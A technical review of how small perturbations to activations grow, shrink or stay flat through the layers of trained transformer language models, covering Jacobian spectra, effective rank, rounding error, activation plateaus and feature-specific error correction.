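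Some models, like DeepSeek's V4, keep several parallel streams, usually four, and mix them with a small matrix H. In hyper-connections, an earlier version of this design, training can set H freely. Each sub-layer multiplies the existing streams by its own H, so the product of all the H matrices replaces the identity path.

That product can become very large. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a model of this kind with 27 billion weights at DeepSeek. The product's largest row or column sum, ignoring signs, peaked at about 3,000. For a 4 × 4 matrix, this means a top gain of at least 1,500, before counting any response from attention or the MLPs. The loss suddenly rose around step 12,000, when the gradients also became unstable.

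Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, forces H to have no negative entries and makes each row and column add up to 1, so that even a product of many such matrices cannot lengthen a vector. With two streams, for example, H might have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A change that is the same in both streams keeps its size, while equal and opposite changes shrink to 80 percent at each step and to less than a thousandth of their original size after 32 steps. The constraint does not prevent this decay, so differences between the streams can fade unless the sub-layers renew them.

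Xie and colleagues alternately rescale the rows and columns for 20 rounds, which satisfies the constraint only approximately. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that no finite number of rounds guarantees an exact result and names two later variants, mHC-lite and KromHC, that satisfy the constraint exactly. The error was small in the 27-billion-weight model, where the largest sum over the whole depth was about 1.6 instead of 3,000, and training was stable.

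The unconstrained model still learned despite its large gain. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 48.9, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary single-stream model and 51.0 for the constrained one. The constrained and unconstrained models' gains differed by a factor of nearly 2,000, but this difference affected the final scores much less than the stability of training.

The constraint does not cover the sub-layers' updates, which can still grow too large. In the constrained design, each update is multiplied by weights between 0 and 2 as it enters the streams. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model with this design, weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the updates until large outliers built up in the deeper layers. The model's developers gradually reduced the range to between 0 and 1 during training. Xie and colleagues did not measure how much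 perturbations grow through the whole model.

### Comparing the depth profiles

The studies of trained models agree that growth changes with depth, but they don't agree on how.

| Study | What it measured | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | Each layer's top gain relative to the stream | Every layer expands after training |
| Jaca and colleagues | Length of one small perturbation | Rises, levels off, then falls |
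| Muhtar and colleagues | Distance of each layer's Jacobian from the identity | Falls |
| Sun and colleagues | Heat maps of averaged Jacobians | Approach the identity |

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the stream of LLaMA-2-7B at different layers and tracked the noise's share of the stream's length through all the later layers. When the noise started at 1 percent of the stream, its share grew from most early starting layers and shrank from most middle and late ones, though starting layers only a few positions apart could give quite different results. When the noise started at 0.01 percent, its share grew all the way to the last layer from each of the three starting layers they show (1, 12 and 24).

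The result for the larger noise fits the plateau that Jaca and colleagues found. A perturbation of constant length shrinks relative to a growing stream, so one study can report a plateau in length and the other a decline in relative size even if perturbations behave the same way in both models. The result for the smaller noise is harder to reconcile with the plateau, because it means the perturbation grows faster than the stream even in the middle layers.

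Numerical precision might explain the disagreement. Numbers in the 16-bit format that Jaca and colleagues used can have rounding errors of up to 0.05 percent, five times the size of the smaller noise. If Jing and colleagues also ran their model in 16 bits, the two runs would round differently at every layer, and the difference between them would grow even if the network amplified nothing. Rounding errors would become less important gradually as the noise grew, so they could also produce the smooth transition between the two patterns that Jing and colleagues argue rules out a numerical artefact. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit numbers would show whether rounding explains the disagreement.

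One experiment suggests that small changes shrink. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, and compared the altered stream with the unaltered one. The part of the difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially over the later layers, and the angle between the two streams also shrank. Growth of the stream alone could explain the smaller angle but not the decay along the vector, so later layers must have written something in the opposite direction. The rest of the difference may still have grown in other directions, which measuring along the added vector would miss.

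The effect of noise on the output also depends on how many places it is added. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, studied networks with noise in every layer, as happens when a model runs with low-precision numbers. If the noise from each layer has the same relative size at the output, the total squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers. Quadrupling the number of layers then doubles the length of the error vector, even though no layer amplifies the noise. In the networks Tarawneh trained, this dependence on depth was removed either by Pre-LayerNorm or by scaling each layer's update by one over the square root of the depth.

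For GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers, Tarawneh could use a model's response to very small noise to predict how much noise it would tolerate. The prediction requires the response per unit of noise to stay constant as the noise gets smaller, and two small Pythia models failed this check. Farid's results also call for caution, because his exponents describe infinitesimal perturbations, and perturbations large enough to matter may grow differently in Pythia models.

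## Which directions survive to the last layer?

A stack of layers can lengthen a few perturbations a thousandfold and shrink the rest almost to zero. The stack's largest singular value gives the gain only for the perturbation that grows most, so researchers need the remaining singular values to find out what happens to the others. Fernando and Guitchounts studied these values in three trained language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where about seven directions account for most of the squared gain.

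### Why eigenvalues can mislead

A layer can lengthen a perturbation even when all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are below 1. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the Jacobian has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the layer turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The singular values, which here are the largest and smallest factors by which the Jacobian can scale a perturbation's length, are 10.02 and 0.025.

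If the same layer acts repeatedly, its eigenvalues eventually determine whether a perturbation grows or shrinks. The length of the perturbation (0, 1) stays above its initial value of 1 through the seventh application, but falls to about 0.2 by the tenth.

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (which may be complex). Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the two can't differ as they do in the example. The example matrix is not normal, because all its eigenvectors lie along (1, 0).

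In a transformer, eigenvalues are even less informative because every layer has its own weights. Suppose the next layer has rows (0.5, 0) and (10, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are also 0.5, but together the two layers lengthen a perturbation in one direction a hundredfold. A stack that alternates between the two layers has a top gain of about ten per layer at any depth.

Eigenvalues do constrain the product of a matrix's singular values, which must equal the product of the eigenvalues' absolute values (0.25 in the example). With the eigenvalues fixed, a larger gain in one direction therefore requires a smaller gain in another.

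### Early and late layers

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. OLMo's developers also published its untrained weights (step 0), which makes it possible to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

Self-alignment, measured for each layer, is the overlap between the 64 input directions that the layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

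| Average self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, random weights | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The trained models all move towards symmetry with depth. Training made OLMo less symmetric throughout, most of all in the early and middle layers.

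Llama's early layers redirect perturbations and also stretch them very unevenly. In the first five layers, the largest gain is about a million times the smallest. This ratio drops to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rises again to at least 100,000 in the last twelve. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers near-pure rotators, but the term is loose because a pure rotation is a normal matrix that preserves every length.

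They also stress that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues are complex, which means the layer rotates vectors within some plane as it rescales them. That share alone is not very informative, because a random matrix of this size has about 99 percent complex eigenvalues and the angle of rotation can be tiny.

The symmetry of the late layers seems to come mostly from the identity path. With the identity removed, self-alignment stays below about 0.20 in every Llama layer, and the size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. If responses are on average at right angles to the perturbation, the typical response shrinks from about 3.6 times the length of a random perturbation to 0.6 times. The late blocks therefore respond more weakly, as one would expect when the residual stream grows, but are not symmetric themselves.

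Fernando and Guitchounts also examined which entries of the stream vector each layer amplifies, grouping entries whose values vary together across texts. In 24 of trained OLMo's 32 layers, changes to entries linked to several groups grew more than those to entries linked to one group, while the random network showed no such difference in any layer. The effect was modest, with a median of a quarter of a standard deviation, and in Gemma it was more often reversed.

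### The fall in effective rank

To count the directions that carry a perturbation through several layers, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians and computed each singular value's share of the total squared gain, p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j². The effective rank is

exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

Ten equal gains give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant gain gives a value close to 1.

| | Last layer alone | Full stack |
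|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained | 436 | 6.7 |
| OLMo, random weights | 4,006 | 326 |
| OLMo, trained | not stated | 42 |
| Gemma, trained | not stated | 5.9 |

The calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the effective ranks for Llama and for OLMo's full stack can't exceed 512, and the 436 and 326 are probably too low. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained OLMo's 42 as two orders of magnitude below its value before training, but this compares a full stack with a single layer. For the full stack, training lowered the effective rank about eightfold, or more if the cutoff lowered the starting value.

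A product of many matrices can strongly amplify some directions while strongly suppressing others. If a perturbation in one direction grows at an exponential rate of 0.2 per layer and a perturbation in another shrinks at 0.1, then after 32 layers the first is about 600 times its original length and the second is about 4 percent of its original length. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) prove that in random networks without residual connections, the leading singular values each approach a different exponential rate, so the gaps between them widen with depth.

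This separation doesn't require neighbouring layers to cooperate. It can therefore coexist with the low alignment ratios in Pythia.

Residual connections counteract the loss of directions. Everett tested untrained networks of 48 MLP blocks, with a residual connection around every group of four. The effective rank fell within each group and rose again where the identity path rejoined. Residual connections also help preserve directions in untrained OLMo, since almost all its layers are close to the identity. Training strengthened the layers' responses and made them stretch directions more unevenly, and these differences multiplied from layer to layer.

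### Averaged texts and isolated tokens

The effective rank also depends on whether the product uses Jacobians from one text or Jacobians averaged over many texts. Fernando and Guitchounts say they use averages for the experiment in the next subsection, but do not say so for the main products. The two calculations give similar effective ranks, 6.7 and 7.1 for Llama and 42 and 55.5 for OLMo.

Averaging Jacobians over texts can raise the effective rank. Suppose a layer has gains of 10 and 1 along two axes for one text, and 1 and 10 for another. The effective rank is about 1.06 for each text, but the average Jacobian has two gains of 5.5 and an effective rank of 2. Averaging can also hide a direction that the layer amplifies. If the layer multiplies a perturbation along that direction by 5 for one text and by −5 for the other, the average is zero.

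Ostrow and colleagues describe the directions that survive averaging as those whose effects are coherent across contexts. The averages may therefore miss effects that matter in a particular text. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, a blog post on a modified Jacobian lens, reports that the modified lens reveals relevant concepts that the original, averaged lens misses entirely.

Giving each block a single token also affects the result. In a real text, the last token would divide its attention between itself and earlier tokens, which would weaken the direct route through attention. For an earlier token, the calculation omits every route to later positions, and these routes could carry directions that don't survive at the token's own position.

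*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) included the other tokens and also found very low rank, in models with 3 to 70 billion weights. For each text, Golden calculated one matrix per input token, and together these matrices reproduce the model's output almost exactly. But the method holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's activation function fixed, so the matrices describe how the model produces this output and don't show how the output would respond to a perturbation.

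### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the bottleneck comes from the eigenvalues or from non-normality. They used the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

J = Q (Λ + N) Q*

Q changes between coordinate systems with perpendicular axes, and Q* reverses the change. Λ contains the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. In the two-dimensional example at the start of this section, the only nonzero entry in N is the 10. The experiment multiplied N by a number c in every layer, left Q and Λ unchanged, and recomputed the product.

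| Effective rank of the full stack | c = 0 (N removed) | c = 1 (trained) | c = 2 (N doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. The rule about products of singular values helps explain why. If the eigenvalues stay the same, so does the product of all the stack's gains, so a larger N that raises the biggest gains must lower others.

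Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that removing the non-normal part, N, largely eliminates the bottleneck. That fits OLMo, whose effective rank returns almost to the random network's 326, although the cutoff at 512 limits both numbers. It fits Llama less well, because an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1 percent of 4,096. The layers' normal parts alone produce a 90-fold reduction, and N adds another sixfold reduction. The exact split is somewhat arbitrary, since Q and N depend on the order of the eigenvalues.

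One control replaced N with random numbers of the same overall size. The effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the bottleneck doesn't come from the size of N alone. The comparison is imperfect, however, because adding a full random matrix also changes the eigenvalues.

Another control kept N and the eigenvalues but gave each layer random axes. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, while OLMo's rose to 305, so OLMo's bottleneck evidently depends on how the axes of different layers line up. Neighbouring layers also overlap more in OLMo. With the identity removed, the overlap between the directions one layer writes to and those the next layer reads from averages 3.8 times the chance level in OLMo, but only 1.2 times in Llama.

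### Does the bottleneck limit how many features can pass?

Effective rank weights every direction by its squared gain, so it can be low even when every direction survives to the last layer. A stack that multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged loses nothing, but its effective rank is 7.1. Everett's version of the measure, which uses gains without squaring them, gives about 142 for the same stack. The low effective rank therefore can't serve as an upper bound on the number of independent features that one run of the model can carry from input to output, which is how Fernando and Guitchounts interpret it.

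Islam and colleagues found a tiny smallest singular value for Llama, which suggests that the model shrinks some directions severely. But a direction with a modest gain can still be important. A feature that normally changes the stream by 10 along a direction with a gain of 1 affects the last layer as much as one that normally changes it by 0.01 along a direction with a gain of 1,000.

A direction's effect on the prediction also depends on how the model uses the final vector. In the Jacobian lens, a direction's effect on a token's score is its gain multiplied by how well the resulting output matches that token's output vector, as Ostrow and colleagues' formula shows. A long output that matches no token well therefore has little effect on the prediction.

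*an exploration of the j lens*, an unfinished blog analysis of Gemma-4-31B, measured effects by their length in the final residual stream and found that a few directions dominated the averaged Jacobian. But the model's final normalisation shrinks some entries of the residual stream about 30 times as much as others. After accounting for this, the analysis found that the dominant directions had little influence on the token scores, and steering the model along them changed little.

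The bottleneck also applies to one input at a time, and different directions may survive for another text. If seven directions survived for each text and no two texts shared any, about 600 texts would cover all 4,096.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated how many directions matter across texts. They defined this number as the effective rank of the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from a layer to the token scores. Averaging JᵀJ instead of J prevents effects with opposite signs in different texts from canceling out. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated an effective rank of about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304.

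The estimate is indirect and very uncertain. Sarkar and Deka used sparse autoencoders, which break stream vectors into large sets of features, and counted how many features clearly affected the output as the sets grew. They then fitted a curve to four points and extrapolated from it. Their bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the possible maximum. Another statistic from the same data gives about 280. Even 280 is far more than seven, though Fernando and Guitchounts used a different model, starting layer and method.

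The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, so it has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that only a relatively small number of them are strongly active at once. A model can therefore use many features across different texts even if it carries only a few in each.

### Do displaced states return to their original path?

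A perturbation fades if later layers suppress its direction, and the residual stream returns to the values it would have had without the perturbation. If later layers amplify that direction, the perturbed and unperturbed activations move further apart. The same model can therefore look self-correcting in one experiment and unstable in another, depending on which directions are perturbed.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested this in *Transformer Dynamics*, using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They found the plane in which the residual stream's vectors vary most, replaced the vector at one layer with various points in that plane, and followed the result through the next six blocks. Vectors displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back fairly close to the original path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those displaced at layer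 31 strayed even further.

A later conference version of *Transformer Dynamics* instead describes a pull back towards the original position after displacements at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts call this result preliminary.

The design also makes recovery hard to judge. Replacing a vector with a point in a plane erases everything the vector contained outside that plane, which is much more than a small perturbation. The two paths could meet again in the plane and still differ in the other 4,094 dimensions. Also, a state displaced at layer 31 has only one block left to recover.

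A perturbation can also fade along its original direction while its effects continue in other directions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, steering vectors decayed along their own direction, but the model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, could still detect them. When researchers added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it answered correctly up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance.

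In the same study, the researchers traced how this information spreads by adding the vector at layer 2 in a version with five sentences. In the next layer, all 32 attention heads at the final token shifted their attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. When the researchers read out an answer from the final token's stream, it was right 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. The information had moved to another position and into other directions, a route that the isolated-token Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts would miss.

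When researchers added the vectors at layers 11 to 20, the model's answers were no better than chance. They attribute this partly to active recovery, but these vectors also had fewer layers left in which to influence the answer.

Recovery can also be lopsided during text generation, where each new token feeds back into the next run. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal activations at a single generation step turned a correct answer into a false one in 58 to 67 percent of cases, whichever step was altered. Changes in the opposite direction corrected a false answer in at most 29 percent of cases.

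## How does the response depend on the size of the change?

A Jacobian describes the response to an infinitesimally small perturbation, but actual perturbations have a finite size. In a linear model, the Jacobian would describe the response at any size, because doubling the perturbation would double the resulting difference without changing its direction. Trained models are approximately linear only for a middle range of perturbation sizes. Rounding errors swamp the response to smaller perturbations, and larger ones can change the output abruptly.

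The table gives perturbation sizes as the studies report them. They are not on a common scale, because the studies perturb different models at different layers, and some measure size as a length, while others measure it as an angle or as a fraction of the distance to another vector.

| Size of the change | Observation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length below about 10⁻¹⁰ at the input, 32-bit numbers | Output stays exactly the same | Llama 3.1 8B |
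| Tiny steps at the input, 32-bit numbers | Long flat stretches and sudden jumps | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Length 0.1 at the input, 32-bit numbers | Gain depends on direction | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Small changes above the 16-bit rounding error | Length of the response is proportional to size | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Rotation of up to about 40° in an early layer | Predicted probabilities barely change | GPT-2 small |
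| Length 21 to 26 in an early layer, about 40 percent of the vector's own length | Output changes fastest | GPT-2 small |
| Roughly half the distance to another prompt's vector | Output switches from one prompt's to the other's | OLMo and Qwen2, 0.5 to 7 billion weights |

### Changes as small as rounding errors

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. A 32-bit number near 0.01, for example, can change only in steps of about 10⁻⁹. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over 4,096 entries, should change each entry by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². If the entries are typically near 0.01, most of them round back to their old values, and only those very close to zero, where the steps are finer, change.

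Islam and colleagues explored this range in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using general-knowledge questions and harmful requests as prompts. They increased a perturbation to the input embedding in tiny increments and recorded the last vector before the model computes its token scores. This vector changed in a staircase pattern, staying exactly the same over many increments and then jumping.

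They divided each change in the output by the size of the step that caused it. The median result was zero for both models and both sets of prompts, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps left the output unchanged, but a jump of 10⁻⁴ across a step of 10⁻¹¹ counts as a gain of 10 million. The jumps were small, and over a whole sweep the output drifted by at most 0.0001 to 0.015, depending on the model and the prompts.

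The gain also lost its dependence on direction. For a perturbation of length 0.1, the directions with larger singular values grew more, as the Jacobian predicts. At 10⁻¹⁰, directions from across the whole range of singular values all grew by similar, very large factors, and so did a random direction. A rough formula for the measured gain D at size ε accounts for both results:

D(ε) ≈ c/ε + g

Here g is the Jacobian's gain for the direction, and c is the typical size of the rounding error in the output. If c is 10⁻⁴ and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the first term is a million and the second is at most 615, so the direction hardly matters. If ε is 0.1 instead, the first term is only 0.001.

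Islam and colleagues also searched along each of Llama's 4,096 singular directions for the largest perturbation that left the output unchanged. The average was 9 × 10⁻¹¹, and it depended little on the singular value. Along the least sensitive direction, the Jacobian predicts that a perturbation of this size changes the output by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, far too little to alter the computed result. Slightly larger perturbations still altered it, because once a single input entry has a new value, later sums round differently.

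They call this range chaotic, but they explain that their measurements describe the finite-precision program, not the mathematical function it approximates. Their other results support this distinction. The same pattern appears at larger perturbations in a 16-bit format and at much smaller ones in 64-bit numbers, as one would expect if rounding causes it. Averaging also largely removes the pattern. Along the most stretched direction, where the Jacobian gives a gain of 615, a single pair of runs gave a gain above 900. When they added tiny random shifts to the input and averaged 100 runs, the estimate settled near 600. The shifts change the rounding errors from run to run but leave the underlying gain almost the same.

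Rounding errors can change the winning token when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. Islam and colleagues mapped the winning token around such a point, on a grid that extended only 10⁻⁸ in each direction. About 16 percent of neighbouring grid points had different winners, and the map split into roughly 800 patches. For the ordinary prompts, the jumps were much too small to change the winner. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the smallest gap between the top two scores equalled the average gap to four decimal places.

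### Bounds on accumulated rounding errors

Every layer rounds its own results and also passes on the errors of earlier layers. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive worst-case bounds on the total. Their main tool is the condition number, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a small error in its input. For a pre-LayerNorm MLP, their bound has roughly this form:

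new error ≤ (1 + ωκ) × old error + new rounding error

The factor ω measures the size of the MLP's weights, and κ is the normalisation's condition number, which falls as the stream vector gets longer. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that numerical stability depends on both the weights and the growth of the stream. If the stream vector's length grows in proportion to depth, the product of the factors grows as a power of depth instead of exponentially, much as it does for random weights.

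Smaller weights therefore do not automatically make a model more accurate. Halving the weights that write updates into the stream halves ω, but if the stream also becomes half as long, κ doubles and the bound on the relative error stays the same. Experiments with GPT-2 matched this prediction.

The same analysis gives a bound for attention that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, whereas Jaca and colleagues found that attention's top gain grows with the square root of that number. The results are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured the perturbation's total length over all positions, while the bound applies to the largest perturbation at any one position, which doesn't grow when attention copies a perturbation to other tokens.

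Worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) derives a bound that multiplies each layer's rounding error by a factor of 1 + ρ for every later layer, where ρ is the top gain of the later layer's update. In the trained Pythia-160M, multiplying the layers' top gains together would allow an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ to grow to 3 million, but the actual top gain of the whole stack would allow it to reach at most 0.00006.

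A bound that is much too large can still indicate where rounding error is likely to be high. Baek turned the formula into a risk score for GPT-2, and the score correlated with the actual rounding error in all 18 runs. Including the amplification by later layers improved the correlation in 17 of them. The score ranked individual layers less accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.36.

### The range of proportional response

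Once a perturbation is well above the rounding error, the response becomes proportional to it. Jaca and colleagues varied the size r of their perturbations and found that the difference in the middle layers grew as r to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response has an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.993, a perturbation 1,000 times as large produces a difference about 950 times as large.

For very small r, the difference stopped shrinking and stayed at a floor, which corresponds to the constant c in the formula for D. This floor matches the spacing between neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format the model ran in, which is about 0.0005 for numbers between 0.5 and 1.

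An exponent close to 1 is limited evidence for a linear response, because the fit tests only the response's length, while a linear approximation also predicts its direction. If the response turned by 60 degrees as the perturbation grew, but its length stayed exactly proportional to the perturbation's size, the exponent would be 1 and the linear prediction's error would be as large as the response itself.

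A linear approximation fails in another way for f(x) = |x|. Starting from x = 0, the response is always as large as the change, so the exponent is again 1. But changes of 0.1 and −0.1 both raise the output by 0.1, whereas a linear approximation would predict opposite responses. Comparing the actual difference with the vector Jδ would reveal both kinds of error. Methods that chain linear approximations need the direction to be right as well as the length.

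### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested how far they could move an activation (a vector that the model computes inside its layers) before the model's output changed. They rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small towards random directions without changing its length. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change at once.

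An activation plateau is the flat area around a real activation. Vectors at this point in the model typically have a length of about 56, so rotating one by 40 degrees moves it by about 38, more than two-thirds of its length.

Part of the flatness comes from how Heimersheim and Mendel measured the output. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which grows as the square of a small change, so a response one tenth as large registers as one hundredth. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between final-layer vectors instead, and they describe the first part of the curve as linear. But the measure cannot explain why real and artificial starting points behave differently, because Heimersheim and Mendel used KL divergence for both.

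Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the plateau ended sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it in a random direction. They call the directions towards real activations "sensitive directions". In a later note on the post, Heimersheim was less confident in this result, because the choice of random directions might explain much of it.

Giglemiani and colleagues pushed 1,000 activations towards other real activations and towards random points with the same mean and covariance. The output changed fastest after an average distance of 21 towards real activations and 26 towards random points. The standard deviation was about 5 in each case, so the two groups overlap.

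The same researchers built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features. When they matched how often the features occur and how similar their directions are, pushing towards these activations had almost the same effect as pushing towards real ones. But the plateaus around them were weaker than those around real ones, so a plausible mix of features is not enough to create a full plateau.

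### What lies between two real activations

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's vector after the first layer from each of two prompts. They replaced the first vector with successive points on the straight line to the second. For each point, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final vector had moved from its original position.

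For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was", one ending in "very" and the other in "in", the final vector of the small model Qwen2-0.5B hardly moved at first as the change grew, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that trained models have stable regions, where the output changes little, separated by narrow boundaries. Similar prompts tend to share a region.

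They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In models with random weights, the curve was close to a straight line. The jump became sharper as training progressed, and it was sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions are much larger than the regions on which a network is exactly linear. In a network with ReLU, all inputs that activate the same set of neurons form one such linear region, called a polytope. Qwen2 uses a smooth activation function, but one can still count the MLP gates that change sign. On a path that crossed a single boundary between stable regions in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone. The output can therefore stay nearly constant across many small changes in the computation.

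### How layers build up a plateau

Experiments with GPT-2 Large suggest that plateaus come from the MLPs. Holding the output of every attention sub-layer at its average along the path hardly changed the curve, but doing the same with the MLPs removed the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same curves as the ordinary one. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the plateaus mainly to the MLPs.

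The freezing experiment shows that plateaus require the MLPs to respond to the change. It is weaker evidence of how the MLPs produce the plateaus, because freezing them all also removes much of the network's nonlinearity, and a model closer to linear would have a straighter curve anyway.

The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper with every additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. The MLPs' Jacobians were also larger near the boundary than near either prompt. Even modest differences in gain can compound quickly across layers. If each layer shrinks a perturbation by 5 percent near the two prompts and grows it by 20 percent at the boundary, ten layers multiply it by about 0.6 and 6.2 respectively, a tenfold difference.

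Geometry alone can also produce a mild jump. Along a straight line between two vectors of equal length, the vector is shortest at the midpoint, so a step of the same size changes its direction most there. For two perpendicular vectors, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, and the sub-layers respond to direction because they normalise their input. But most of the effect must come from training, because models with random weights have the same geometry and give nearly straight curves, and Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus even when they kept the vector's length constant.

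### The error-correction hypothesis

The leading explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly affects the readings of the others. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of 1/64. If 100 features are active, each with strength 1, a typical inactive feature gets a false reading of about 0.16. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress small readings while letting large ones through.

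This would explain both plateaus and sensitive directions. A random perturbation of length 10 changes a typical feature's reading by only about 0.16, so the model would treat most of it as noise. But a perturbation of length 1 along a feature's own direction changes that feature's reading by 1, which is enough to switch the feature on.

Other explanations don't require a special mechanism for features. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the plateau result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves strangely when given vectors unlike those that occurred in training. Training might also make the model robust to small changes in general, or real activations might lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, with the layers moving nearby points back onto it.

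The sharpening during training is also inconclusive. A forum version of *Characterizing stable regions* suggests that outputs within a region become more alike, which could be error correction, while existing regions split, which could mean that the model is learning finer distinctions.

### Testing features against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. If a model protects individual features against noise, it should be more sensitive to a feature's own direction than to a mixture of two features. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 towards various directions and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. For mixtures of two directions, they fitted the equation

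(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

Here a and b are the two components of a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and A and B are the sizes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, the pure directions have no advantage over their mixtures in reaching the threshold. With a larger p, mixtures need a larger perturbation, and with an infinite p, each direction would have its own independent threshold.

Many of the tests used candidate feature directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The median p for these directions was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, and p was also above 2 in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave 2.19, while random directions gave 2.02. Rotating the candidate directions towards random ones gradually lowered p to 2.

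The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs a perturbation only about 5 percent larger than a pure direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true difference is probably larger, because their directions match the model's features only imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, a difference of 12 to 15 percent. Using directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features lowered p to between 2.3 and 2.6. But the toy network has only two layers, so its values may not carry over to language models.

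A direction with p above 2 also isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Stable regions could also explain the result. A direction built from two kinds of real text may point straight at a neighbouring region, while a mixture points between two regions. The experiment therefore shows that models respond differently to some meaningful directions, but not that the purpose is to remove noise.

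### Testing for basins

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins, regions where nearby activations stay closer together than in the surrounding space. They moved along circles through real activations in Llama, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. In many of these experiments, they removed all context except a start-of-text token, so the results reflect mainly the MLPs.

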